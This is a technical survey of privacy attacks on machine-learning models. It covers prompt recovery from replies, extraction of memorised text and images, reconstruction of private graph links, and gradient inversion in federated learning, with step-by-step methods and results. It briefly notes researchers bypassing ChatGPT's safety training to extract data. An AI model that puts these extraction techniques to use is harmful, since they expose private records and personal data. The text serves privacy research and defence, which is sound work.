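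Simply asking a model to repeat its prompt sometimes works better than a more sophisticated attack. On Llama 2 without chat training, the best of several such requests recovered 64.5% of the conversation prompts, compared with 35% for the attack on probabilities. No such request recovered an exact prompt from the chat version. *PTP* (2026) needs only the text of the reply and uses a model trained on reversed text to predict the prompt backwards. It defines success as finding a prompt that could have produced the reply, and several different prompts may meet that condition.

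### Extracting memorised text

Training-data extraction, in contrast, targets memorised records from the training set. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50. If the attacker samples from the model's own probabilities, the chance of success on one attempt is

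$$q = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If every token has probability 0.99, $q$ is 61%. At 0.9 it is 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is less than one in $10^{15}$. Extraction therefore requires near-certainty at almost every token, which helps explain why it can fail on texts whose membership is easy to detect.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) accounts for repeated attempts to extract a passage. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-q)^n$. At $q = 0.5\%$, about 135 attempts give an even chance of extracting the passage. A test that always takes the most likely next token could miss it.

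An attacker without a starting document can generate a lot of text and use membership scores to pick out what the model probably memorised. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers have extracted gigabytes of training text from various language models, including ChatGPT, whose safety training they bypassed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites near-complete reconstructions of some copyrighted books from openly released models. But memorisation is uneven, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

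A model can reproduce a training text without having memorised it. For example, it can continue a list of consecutive numbers it has never seen, or repeat any paragraph that the attacker puts in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends running the same procedure on comparable text from outside the training set. This control serves the same purpose as the word-counting classifiers in membership inference.

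A failed extraction is equally weak evidence of safety. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns that a low risk under one procedure doesn't imply a low risk under another. For example, diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so an attacker with a redacted copy of the training data can ask for the missing names and addresses. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) used this method on fine-tuned models and recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal information as they did by giving the models only the beginning of each text.

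### Extracting memorised pictures

The generate-and-filter approach also works on image generators, with a different filter. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took captions from Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images for each. Different random starting points should give different pictures, so they flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical.

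| Model | Training images targeted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 by pixel distance, 109 including matches judged by eye |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

These counts include only near-copies of particular training images. A new but recognisable portrait of Barack Obama didn't count, although most attacks on face classifiers would treat it as a success. Plain pixel distance was unreliable on small pictures, because different pictures of blue sky can have very similar pixels. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues therefore required a generated image to be much closer to one training image than to that image's nearest neighbours. They found 1,280 training images among about a million samples from 16 models.

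### Does duplication explain both?

Duplication, model size and prompt length are among the strongest known influences on extraction from language models, according to research reviewed in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). For image generators, *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists duplication, model size and training set size.

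There is good reason to expect duplication to have the same effect on images and text. If a training set contains $k$ copies of a record, whether an image or a passage, each pass adds $k$ gradients for it, roughly as if the developer had multiplied its loss by $k$.

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. This fits a link between duplication and memorisation, but the evidence is less decisive than it looks because Nasr and colleagues deliberately searched among duplicates. Duplication isn't necessary, since the three unusual images that Imagen reproduced each appeared only once in its training data. Imagen was larger than Stable Diffusion and trained for longer on fewer images, and any of these differences could have contributed.

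Duplication can also make an image easier to extract but its membership harder to infer. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the images whose membership was hardest to detect were all duplicates. If one copy is in the training set and an identical one is not, the model gives the same output for both, so an attack cannot tell which was the member.

A language model needs the right opening words to reproduce a memorised passage, much as an image generator often needs the right caption to reproduce a training image. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) builds on evidence that certain trigger words in a prompt cause the model to reproduce training images. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces part of the effect to the padding after a short prompt, which repeats nearly the same embedding many times and so amplifies that embedding's influence.

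The principle that repetition makes a record easier to extract therefore transfers well between text and images, and the generate-and-filter algorithm transfers with a new test for memorised output. The success rates don't transfer, because extraction is judged by 50 exact tokens in text and by a near-identical picture in images. Developers who remove duplicates also have to decide what counts as one. Nasr and colleagues compared image embeddings because looking for identical files would have missed many near-copies. In text, a filter for exact copies would similarly miss many quotations, reformatted documents and paraphrases.

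## Reconstructing the links of a private graph

Most reconstruction attacks on graph models try to recover the links. An attacker can often collect the nodes' features from public sources, such as social network profiles, while the links may record private friendships, payments or messages. Links can also be valuable to the data's owner because they can be expensive to discover. For example, finding out which proteins interact may take costly experiments.

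Links leak because message passing mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. Suppose Ana has a feature of 1, Ben and Carla each have 0, and the only link is between Ana and Ben. A simple model averages each person's feature with those of their neighbours, which gives outputs of 0.5 for Ana and Ben and 0 for Carla. Ben and Carla had the same feature but now have different outputs, which reveals the link.

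An attacker who knows the features and the averaging rule can check all eight possible graphs of three people, and only the true one gives these outputs. But some links don't affect the outputs. If the only link were between Ben and Carla, the outputs would be 1, 0 and 0, the same as with no links, because averaging two equal numbers gives the same number.

### Stealing links by comparing outputs

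*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker may need only the model's outputs to infer links in a private graph. The simplest attack in the paper compares the model's confidence scores for two nodes and predicts a link if the scores are similar. For example, a social network might use another company's software to train a detector of fake accounts, then send that company some of the predictions for debugging. The software company could use those predictions to infer who is friends with whom.

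He et al. attacked two-layer GCNs trained on three citation networks and five chemical datasets. The best of the eight distance measures they tried was one minus the correlation between the two nodes' lists of scores. On test sets with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, its AUC ranged from 0.635 on the chemical dataset ENZYMES to 0.959 on the citation network Citeseer.

The attacker may also know the nodes' features, some of the links, or a separate graph on which to train a shadow model. Each combination of these, including none, gives a different attack, for eight in total. Knowing some of the links helped most. With half of the links as training examples, a classifier had AUCs from 0.882 to 0.973 across the eight datasets, and adding the features raised the range to 0.891–0.999.

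A separate graph helped the attacker less, and worked best when it came from the same field as the private graph. On Citeseer, a citation network, a classifier trained on Cora, another citation network, reached an AUC of 0.965, while one trained on the chemical dataset AIDS reached 0.801.

### Models that accept new nodes

He et al. studied transductive models. The attacker submits a node's identifier and the model looks up its neighbours in the private graph, so the output already reflects the link the attacker wants to find. With an inductive model, the attacker has to supply the neighbours and cannot include a link they don't yet know, so any trace of that link must come from the model's parameters.

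Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, tested this harder case on six graphs. The attacker trains a shadow model on similar data, learns how its outputs differ between linked and unlinked pairs of nodes, and applies this to the target model's outputs. When the attacker submitted each node without neighbours, AUCs ranged from 0.768 to 0.877. Including the known neighbours usually raised the AUC slightly, but adding neighbours of neighbours made almost no further difference.

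The attack also transferred well between datasets. Against a model trained on the LastFM social network, it had an AUC between 0.876 and 0.882 whether the shadow data came from citation networks, shopping records or LastFM itself. The classifier seems to learn a general rule that linked nodes have similar outputs. That rule can predict many links even if the model has memorised none of them.

### One link or the whole graph

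An attacker can turn link membership inference into inversion of the whole graph by repeating it for every pair of nodes, but considering all the pairs together can give better results.

Suppose Ana has links to both Ben and Carla, who have no link to each other. The outputs are 1/3 for Ana and 1/2 for each of the others. An attack that compares outputs would rank Ben and Carla as the pair most likely to be linked, although they are the only pair without a link. Checking every possible graph gives the right answer, because no other graph of three people produces these outputs. But there are about $10^{131}$ possible graphs on 30 nodes, so for realistic graphs the attacker needs a guided search.

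GraphMI, published in 2021, adapts the search used for image inversion. The attacker has the model's parameters, the nodes' features $X$ and their labels $Y$. Each pair of nodes gets a link value $a_{ij}$ that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes gradients usable. Leaving out an adjustment for how many links each node has, the attacker minimises

$$\ell(f_\theta(a, X), Y) + \alpha \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}.$$

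The first term favours graphs on which the model predicts the known labels. The second, called the smoothness term, penalises links between nodes with different features, and the third keeps the graph sparse. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their weights. The attacker uses projected gradient descent, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1 after each step. At the end, the attacker converts the remaining fractions into definite links. This relaxation is simpler than the one for text, because each pair has only two possible final values, while each position in a text has tens of thousands.

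The smoothness term assumes homophily, meaning that linked nodes are similar, so it can steer the search toward the wrong links when linked nodes differ. In the first example, the true link between Ana and Ben has a smoothness penalty of 1, while a false link between Ben and Carla has a penalty of 0.

### Matching the model layer by layer

In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) extend MC-GRA, an attack they introduced in 2023. GraphMI compares only the model's final predictions with the labels. MC-GRA can also use the embeddings from each layer, if the developer has released them or the attacker has otherwise obtained them. It searches for a graph on which the model reproduces the known embeddings at the same layers.

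Let $\hat{A}$ be the candidate adjacency matrix and $A$ the true one. $H^{(\ell)}$ stands for the embeddings at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{Y}$ for the model's outputs, with subscripts showing which graph produced them. The attacker maximises

$$\alpha_p \sum_\ell d\big(H_A^{(\ell)}, H_{\hat{A}}^{(\ell)}\big) + \alpha_o\, d\big(\hat{Y}_A, \hat{Y}_{\hat{A}}\big) + \alpha_s\, d\big(Y, \hat{Y}_{\hat{A}}\big) - \alpha_c R(\hat{A}),$$

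leaving out the terms for anything unavailable. The function $d$ measures whether the pairs of nodes that are similar in one set of vectors are also similar in the other. $R$ is largest when link values are near 0.5, so subtracting it pushes them towards 0 or 1.

The search has four steps:

1. The attacker draws a value for each possible link from an adjustable distribution and adds noise that pushes most values close to 0 or 1.
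2. The attacker runs the target model on this candidate graph.
3. The attacker compares the resulting embeddings and outputs with the known ones.
4. The attacker adjusts the distributions to improve the match, and repeats the process 1,500 times.

The noise makes it harder for the search to settle on a graph that matches only because the features already explain most of the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for comparing early layers, which is that later layers cannot restore information shared by the true and candidate versions once a layer has discarded it. Removing the comparison of hidden layers lowered the AUC on Cora from 0.905 to 0.829, and removing the comparison of outputs instead lowered it to 0.854.

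The 2026 extension, MC-GRA+, adds a preference for links between nodes with different predicted labels. This suits heterophilic graphs but depends on accurate predictions. Even correct labels may narrow the search very little. Zhou and colleagues estimate that in Texas, a network of web pages, links connect about 2.1% of node pairs with different labels and 0.8% of pairs with the same label.

### Results on nine graphs

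The table gives AUCs for attacks on two-layer GCNs. The attacks in the last two columns use up to four signals: the features, the true labels, the embeddings and the model's outputs. For the average, Zhou and colleagues converted each signal into a similarity score for every pair of nodes and weighted the scores equally. The table combines the results for MC-GRA and its extension, MC-GRA+, so it doesn't show how much the extension contributed.

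| Graph | Links joining the same label | Features alone | Labels alone | Average of all signals | MC-GRA or MC-GRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 81% | 0.781 | 0.815 | 0.849 | 0.904 |
| Citeseer (citations) | 74% | 0.881 | 0.779 | 0.907 | 0.931 |
| Polblogs (political blogs) | 91% | none | 0.705 | 0.781 | 0.853 |
| USA (airports) | 70% | none | 0.728 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| Brazil (airports) | 45% | none | 0.613 | 0.717 | 0.760 |
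| AIDS (atoms) | 51% | 0.521 | 0.536 | 0.522 | 0.588 |
| Texas (web pages) | 13% | 0.561 | 0.347 | 0.455 | 0.721 |
| Cornell (web pages) | 9% | 0.626 | 0.422 | 0.328 | 0.674 |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 19% | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.593 | 0.781 |

Label agreement has an AUC below 0.5 on the three web-page graphs, which means that linked pages are less likely than unlinked ones to share a label. If a share $h$ of linked pairs and a share $q$ of unlinked pairs have matching labels, then

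$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + h - q).$$

Labels therefore mislead the attacker when $h$ is smaller than $q$, even if $h$ is fairly large. On Brazil, fewer than half the links join airports with the same label, but matching labels still help the attacker because they are even rarer among unlinked pairs. Polblogs is the most homophilic graph, yet labels reveal less about its links than about Cora's because Polblogs has only two labels, so about half of its unlinked pairs also match.

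Adding signals to the average often didn't help. On Cornell, features alone had an AUC of 0.626, but averaging them with the other three signals lowered it to 0.328, because those three all tended to score unlinked pairs above linked ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the signals may also repeat the same information, and that their scores may have different scales, so the one that varies most dominates the average. They consider scale the main problem because MC-GRA did much better than averaging. But MC-GRA also runs the model on candidate graphs, so its better results don't establish that scale is the main problem.

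The improvement in AUC on Cornell from 0.328 to 0.674 is also less impressive than it looks, because an attacker who knew that linked pages there tend to differ could get 0.672 by reversing the average's ranking. On Texas, reversing the average gives 0.545, well below MC-GRA's 0.721.

Extra information doesn't always improve MC-GRA's results. Zhou and colleagues used it to attack GPR-GNN, a model designed to cope with heterophily. On Citeseer, the attack scored 0.943 with features and embeddings, but only 0.903 when they added the true labels.

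### What public features would reveal anyway

Two papers on the same narrow subject are likely to cite each other, so anyone who reads their abstracts can guess that they are linked. A high AUC may therefore show only that the links were predictable from the features. He et al. found that comparing features directly worked better than comparing model outputs on six of their eight datasets. When the features are public, Zhou et al. identify the relevant quantity as $I(A; H_A \mid X)$, the information that the embeddings give about the links beyond what the features reveal.

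Wu and colleagues compared their attacks with ordinary link predictors, which used either features or measures such as the number of shared neighbours, or both. The table shows the AUCs.

| Graph | Features alone | Best without the model | Model outputs alone | Best with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Pubmed | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.809 | 0.939 |
| DBLP | 0.692 | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.929 |
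| Photo | 0.813 | 0.930 | 0.898 | 0.968 |
| CS | 0.821 | 0.932 | 0.845 | 0.956 |
| LastFM | 0.798 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.930 |

Access to the model improved the best AUC by an average of 0.065. This gain is a fairer measure of leakage than the AUC itself, but it may still overstate leakage because the ordinary predictors were not very good. On Cora, adding features to the predictor's neighbour measures lowered its AUC from 0.820 to 0.769, although a well-trained predictor could have ignored the features.

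Wu and colleagues also found that their attacks detected "surprising" links that the ordinary predictors missed, especially between nodes with dissimilar features. They suggest that the model may have memorised these links. Or the model may have learned which features matter for its task. Two users may have very different profiles but agree on the few features that determine their label, and a classifier trained on features and labels, without links, could produce similar outputs for them too. He and colleagues used such a classifier as a reference in one version of their attack, subtracting the distance between its outputs for two nodes from the distance between the target model's outputs. This correction serves the same purpose as the shadow models in LiRA.

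In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, much of the success on citation networks came from public information. On Cora, averaging only features and labels gave an AUC of 0.849, the same as averaging all four signals. MC-GRA reached 0.840 using the features, the labels and the parameters of a six-layer GraphSAGE model that classified only 14.5% of papers correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among seven subjects. Against GPR-GNN, MC-GRA with features and labels scored 0.892, the same as averaging them without the model.

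The web-page graphs provide stronger evidence that models leak links. MC-GRA with features and GPR-GNN's embeddings reached 0.844 on Texas and 0.843 on Cornell, compared with 0.550 and 0.626 for features alone. The attack didn't use the true labels in either case, so the improvement must come mainly from the model and its embeddings.

In the cleanest test, the developer would withhold a random half of the real links from training, and the attacker would try to tell which half the model had used. Public features cannot separate the two halves except by chance, so success would have to come from the model. Studies by He, Wu and Zhou and their colleagues instead compared linked pairs with unlinked ones, which mixes membership inference with ordinary link prediction. An attacker may also learn a general pattern from the model that exposes links whether or not the developer trained on them, and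 the stricter test would not measure this harm.

LinkTeller, an attack published in 2022, changes one node's features and checks which other nodes' outputs change. If Ana's feature rises from 1 to 2 in the first example, Ben's output rises from 0.5 to 1 and Carla's stays at 0. This reveals that Ana and Ben are connected, however similar or different they are. In a model with several layers, the outputs of more distant nodes can change too, so the attacker has to judge which changes come from direct links. Wu and colleagues point out that LinkTeller also requires a service that holds the complete graph and allows repeated queries about the same nodes.

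### Links from released embeddings

A company may publish node embeddings for others to use in recommendations or search. An attacker who has other graphs with known links can train a decoder to predict links from pairs of embeddings, much as attackers train decoders to recover text. Zhou and colleagues cite two such attacks, from 2020 and 2021. In their own tests, MC-GRA recovered links from a GCN's embeddings without the nodes' features, with AUCs of 0.834 on Cora and 0.887 on Citeseer.

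A single embedding may also represent a whole graph, such as a molecule. Research from 2022 used such embeddings to infer a graph's statistics, test whether it contained a particular subgraph, and reconstruct a candidate for the whole graph. These embeddings usually don't depend on the order of the nodes, so they can reveal the pattern of links without showing which node is which. That may be enough to expose a secret molecule, but a social network without names reveals much less about any one member.

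### Millions of pairs and few links

A graph with $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ possible links, so doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of candidates. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, while Pubmed, with seven times as many papers, has 194 million. MC-GRA adjusts a value for every pair and compares similarities between all the nodes at each step, which soon becomes impractical. Zhou and colleagues suggest considering only each node's nearest neighbours by some measure of similarity. That would reduce the computation, but it could discard many true links on a heterophilic graph.

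As a graph grows, the number of links usually increases much more slowly than the number of node pairs, so a smaller share of pairs is linked and the attack's precision falls. About one pair in 700 is linked in Cora, compared with one in 4,400 in the larger Pubmed graph.

He et al. showed that an attacker can set a threshold without knowing any links, by sorting the distances between outputs into two clusters. On a Citeseer test set in which half the pairs had links, this found 99.1% of the links with a precision of 78.8%. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 27%. But if applied to all 5.5 million pairs in Citeseer, the same attack would find about 4,600 links and wrongly flag about 1.5 million other pairs, for a precision of 0.3%.

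The AUC doesn't reveal this problem. Zhou and colleagues prefer it because it doesn't depend on how many links the attacker tries to name, which makes it suitable for comparing models. But even with MC-GRA's AUC of 0.931 on Citeseer, an average of about 380,000 unlinked pairs rank above each true link. A few badly ranked links could account for much of that average, so the top of the list might still be accurate. Precision among the highest-ranked pairs, or the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, would show whether it is.

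The same attack can be much more useful for answering a narrower question. Suppose an investigator wants to know only about links among 20 colleagues, and 38 of the 190 pairs are linked. At the rates from the Citeseer experiment, the attack would find nearly all 38 links and wrongly flag about 41 pairs, a precision of 48%.

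## Why gradients reveal their inputs, and how images are recovered from them

In federated learning, the server sees how each client's records change the model during training, and those changes can contain the records themselves. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers trained a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights they shared might expose sensitive information, and the project did not continue.

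### What the server receives

In each round, the server sends the current model to the clients. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, each client sends back one gradient, averaged over a batch of its records. In FedAvg, which is closer to real deployments, each client takes many training steps before returning its updated model. The server can subtract the model it sent from the one it receives, but the difference gives only the combined effect of all the steps. A client with 1,000 records that trains for five passes in batches of 50 takes 100 steps, and the server knows the exact starting parameters for only the first.

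An honest-but-curious server follows the rules and analyses what it receives, while a malicious server alters the model it sends out so that the replies reveal more.

### Dividing one gradient by another

A linear layer turns an input $x$ into outputs $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j + b_i$, where the weights $W_{ij}$ and biases $b_i$ are parameters. Let $\delta_i = \partial \ell / \partial z_i$ be the output error, the rate at which the loss changes as output $i$ rises. Raising $W_{ij}$ by a small amount raises $z_i$ by $x_j$ times that amount, and raising $b_i$ raises $z_i$ by the amount itself. By the chain rule,

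$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i.$$

Dividing the first by the second returns $x_j$. For the input (1, 2) and the error (0.5, −1), the client sends

$$\nabla_W \ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla_b \ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing the first row by 0.5 gives (1, 2), and dividing the second row by −1 gives the same vector. The server can recover the input from any one output with a nonzero error. If the layer has no bias, each nonzero row still gives the input up to an unknown scale.

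The bias gradient of a classifier's last layer also reveals the label. With cross-entropy loss, each label's entry in this gradient is the model's confidence in that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. For a single record, only the correct label's entry is therefore negative.

### What survives in a batch

For a batch of $B$ records, the weight gradient is an average of such products:

$$\nabla_W \ell = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{k=1}^{B} \delta_k x_k^\top.$$

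Suppose the batch also contains the record (3, 0), with error (0.5, 2). Division now returns mixtures of the two records. Without the factor $1/B$, which cancels in the division, the weight gradient has rows (2, 1) and (5, −2), and both bias gradients are 1. Dividing each row by its bias gradient gives (2, 1), which is halfway between the two records, and (5, −2), which is not between them.

If the second record had no error at the first output, the first row would again give exactly (1, 2). Zero errors are common because many networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, so a record that gives a neuron a negative value has no error there.

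Even without any zeros, the weight gradient contains information about the batch, because each of its rows is a weighted sum of the inputs. The row space, meaning all combinations of the rows, therefore lies within the span of the inputs. The rank, or number of independent directions among the rows, is at most the number of input vectors. If 20 CIFAR images enter a layer of 200 neurons, the gradient has 200 rows of 3,072 numbers but at most 20 independent directions.

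When the errors are also linearly independent, the row space is exactly the span of the inputs. The server can then rule out any candidate image outside this span, and an unrelated image would almost never lie inside it by chance. Attacks on text and graphs apply the same check to tokens and small subgraphs, because these candidates are few enough to list.

The check becomes useless when there are as many independent input vectors as numbers in each input, because their span then contains every possible input. This happens quickly in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image. With 3 × 3 filters, a CIFAR image has 1,024 patches of 27 numbers each. The first layer's row space is then usually the whole 27-dimensional space, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

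### Adjusting an image until its gradient matches

Gradient matching doesn't need a convenient layer. The attacker looks for the image that would have produced the observed gradient $g^*$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\ d\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y),\ g^*\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(x),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two gradients and $\mathcal{R}$ is again the penalty on implausible images. The attacker infers the label $y$ from the last layer, fills $x$ with random noise, and adjusts the pixels thousands of times to bring the gradient that $x$ would produce closer to $g^*$.

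This is the pixel search used in model inversion, with the gradient as the target instead of a name. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so it constrains the image much more tightly than a label does. But *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) states that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some other batch gives the same gradient. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so exact recovery is impossible in general for batches of more than 77 images, and practical attacks fail on much smaller batches.

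Ligeng Zhu and colleagues introduced gradient matching in 2019. They measured the squared distance between gradients, used no penalty on implausible images, and attacked small networks with smooth sigmoid activations. In 2020 Jonas Geiping and colleagues used one minus the cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions, and added a total variation penalty to discourage static. Their attack worked on deeper networks and larger images. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), both attacks deteriorate for batches of more than eight images, and a later attack with further penalties handled batches of up to 48. Other attacks search a generator's latent space or, like *GUIDE* (2025), use denoising models.

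### Recovering whole batches exactly

Gradient matching recovers approximate images. *SPEAR* (2024) showed that an honest-but-curious server can recover some batches exactly, without knowing the labels or anything about how images look.

The weight gradient equals $DX^\top$, where the columns of $D$ hold the records' errors and the columns of $X$ their inputs. The attacker can easily factor the gradient into matrices $L$ and $R$ with the same sizes as $D$ and $X^\top$, but $(LQ)(Q^{-1}R)$ gives the same product for any invertible $Q$. Under mild conditions, only one $Q$ gives the true errors and inputs, up to the order of the records. SPEAR finds this $Q$ using the zeros that ReLU leaves in $D$, which make up about half of its entries in an untrained network.

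1. The attacker picks $B - 1$ rows of $L$ at random and finds a vector $q$ whose product with each of them is zero.
2. If one record has no error at any of the corresponding neurons, $q$ is usually that record's column of $Q$, up to scale.
3. To check, the attacker computes $Lq$. A correct $q$ gives one record's errors, about half of them zero, while a wrong one gives a mixture with far fewer zeros.
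4. After finding enough candidates, the attacker fixes their scales using the bias gradient, computes the inputs, and checks that they would activate the right neurons.

On fully connected networks, SPEAR recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 images, whether the images were 32 × 32 or 720 × 720, in under three minutes per batch. High resolution did not protect the images because the algebra treats each one as a single vector. Batch size was the main obstacle because each extra record roughly doubles the number of random tries needed. The paper's formula gives about 180,000 tries for a batch of 16 and about 40 million for a batch of 24.

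*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random tries with a search for directions $q$ that make the total size of the entries of $Lq$ small, which favours zeros. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 batches it recovered almost perfectly.

| Neurons in the layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
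| 4,000 | 210 | 7%, or 77% with another search method |

Modern image classifiers seldom begin with a fully connected ReLU layer. In a convolutional network, SPEAR can recover only the features that enter a later fully connected layer. On VGG16, it recovered those features almost perfectly for batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, but turning the features into images required a further search and gave only approximate results.

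### Larger batches, larger images and more local steps

Huang, Gupta and colleagues showed early on, in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and that relaxing these could weaken the attacks substantially. Later studies reached similar conclusions. Du and colleagues tested batches of up to 100 images at resolutions up to 512 × 512, and found that attacks worked well only below about 64 × 64 pixels and 30 images. Even when an attack recovered the outline of a clock, the time was unreadable.

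*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values per image. The bound assumes a strongly convex objective, which has a single minimum, and deep networks don't generally have one. Because it is an upper bound, it also can't prove that an attack must fail. The paper's experiments are better evidence. Reconstruction worsened with larger batches and images, and a single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 was from the smaller ResNet-18.

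Images with the same label are especially hard to separate because their gradients are similar. Gradients also become more alike as a model learns, so attacks work best early in training. Du and colleagues found that reconstructions from one network, VGG-11, were useless after about 15 of 100 rounds. This does not protect a client that took part in the first few rounds, unless training began from an already trained model.

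Gradient matching becomes even harder when the client takes several local steps. Du and colleagues measured reconstruction error on four CIFAR-10 images with LPIPS, a perceptual distance where 0 means identical, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. The error rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. An attacker can try to simulate the client's steps, and *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports using this approach to recover small images after several local epochs. But the attacks Du and colleagues tested failed within ten local steps, even when the attacker knew the client's training settings.

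Yet SPEAR++ succeeded, by a looser standard of image quality, on 92% of batches of 150 images after 75 local steps (15 epochs in mini-batches of 30). The attack may still work because the first layer's weight gradient at every step is a linear combination of the client's own inputs, so the total change stays within their span. With a small learning rate, most neurons also stay active or inactive for the same records. Extra steps over the same records therefore distort the gradient's exact value much more than they raise its rank. Training on more records does raise the rank.

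### Normalisation statistics can help or hinder

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and variance. During training, it uses the current batch's statistics and updates a running average of them for later use. If a client shares that average, the server can search for images that produce matching statistics.

Valadi and colleagues noticed that the server can do better than match the average. By default, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's value. The server knows the old average because it sent it out, so after a single local step it can calculate

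$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}.$$

If the average rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch's mean was 5. Using these exact values improved reconstructions from one version of ResNet-18.

But normalising with the current batch's statistics can also hinder the attack, because it makes the gradient depend on the input in a more complicated way. The table gives results for attacks without a malicious server or a learned image prior. In "inference mode", clients normalise with stored averages, which they would not usually do when training most of these models.

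| Model and data | Client's mode | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution (CIFAR-10) | Training | Recognisable |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution (CIFAR-10) | Training | Failed |
| The same network | Inference | Succeeded |
| Swin-T, one ImageNet photograph | Training | Partial |
| Swin-T, two ImageNet photographs | Training | Failed |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, one ImageNet photograph | Training | Failed |
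| YOLOv8-nano, object detector | Training | Failed |
| YOLOv8-nano | Inference | Faint structure |
| RetinaNet and DETR, object detectors | Either | Failed |

Valadi and colleagues helped the attacker considerably by supplying the labels, switching off dropout and looking for vulnerable images. They still conclude that gradient matching is unlikely to succeed against modern image models in their usual configurations, even with one image per batch.

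### A server that alters the model

A malicious server can create the zeros that SPEAR has to find. In one attack that Guo and colleagues describe, the server inserts a layer in which each neuron activates when an image's brightness exceeds a different threshold. Suppose three images have brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and two neurons have thresholds 0.4 and 0.6. The second and third images activate the first neuron, and only the third activates the second. If the server gives both neurons the same outgoing weights, the third image contributes equally to their gradients. Subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's cancels that contribution, and division then recovers the second image exactly.

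Later attacks find the thresholds by repeated bisection, without knowing how brightness or any other feature is distributed. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one that recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet images from a batch in ten rounds. That attack had no way to check whether the gap between two thresholds contained one record or several very similar ones, so it sometimes returned a mixture of records. The paper's own attack adds an algebraic test that certifies when a gap contains exactly one record, and keeps searching until the test passes.

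Large batches therefore offer little protection against a malicious server, but clients may notice the tampering. Guo and colleagues consider these attacks impractical for that reason, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's parameters before local training begins. A hospital with its own engineers could run this check, but a phone user whose app comes from the company that runs the server has no independent safeguard.

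### How much a failed attack proves

Valadi and colleagues argue that their attacks failed because the gradients contained too little usable information. To test this, they moved in small steps from noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. In 88% to 97% of comparisons for the object detectors in training mode, at least one random step reduced the gradient distance more than the correct step did, so the gradient distance gives a search that starts from noise almost no guidance. For versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T adapted to small images, the correct step nearly always reduced the distance most, but the attack still failed.

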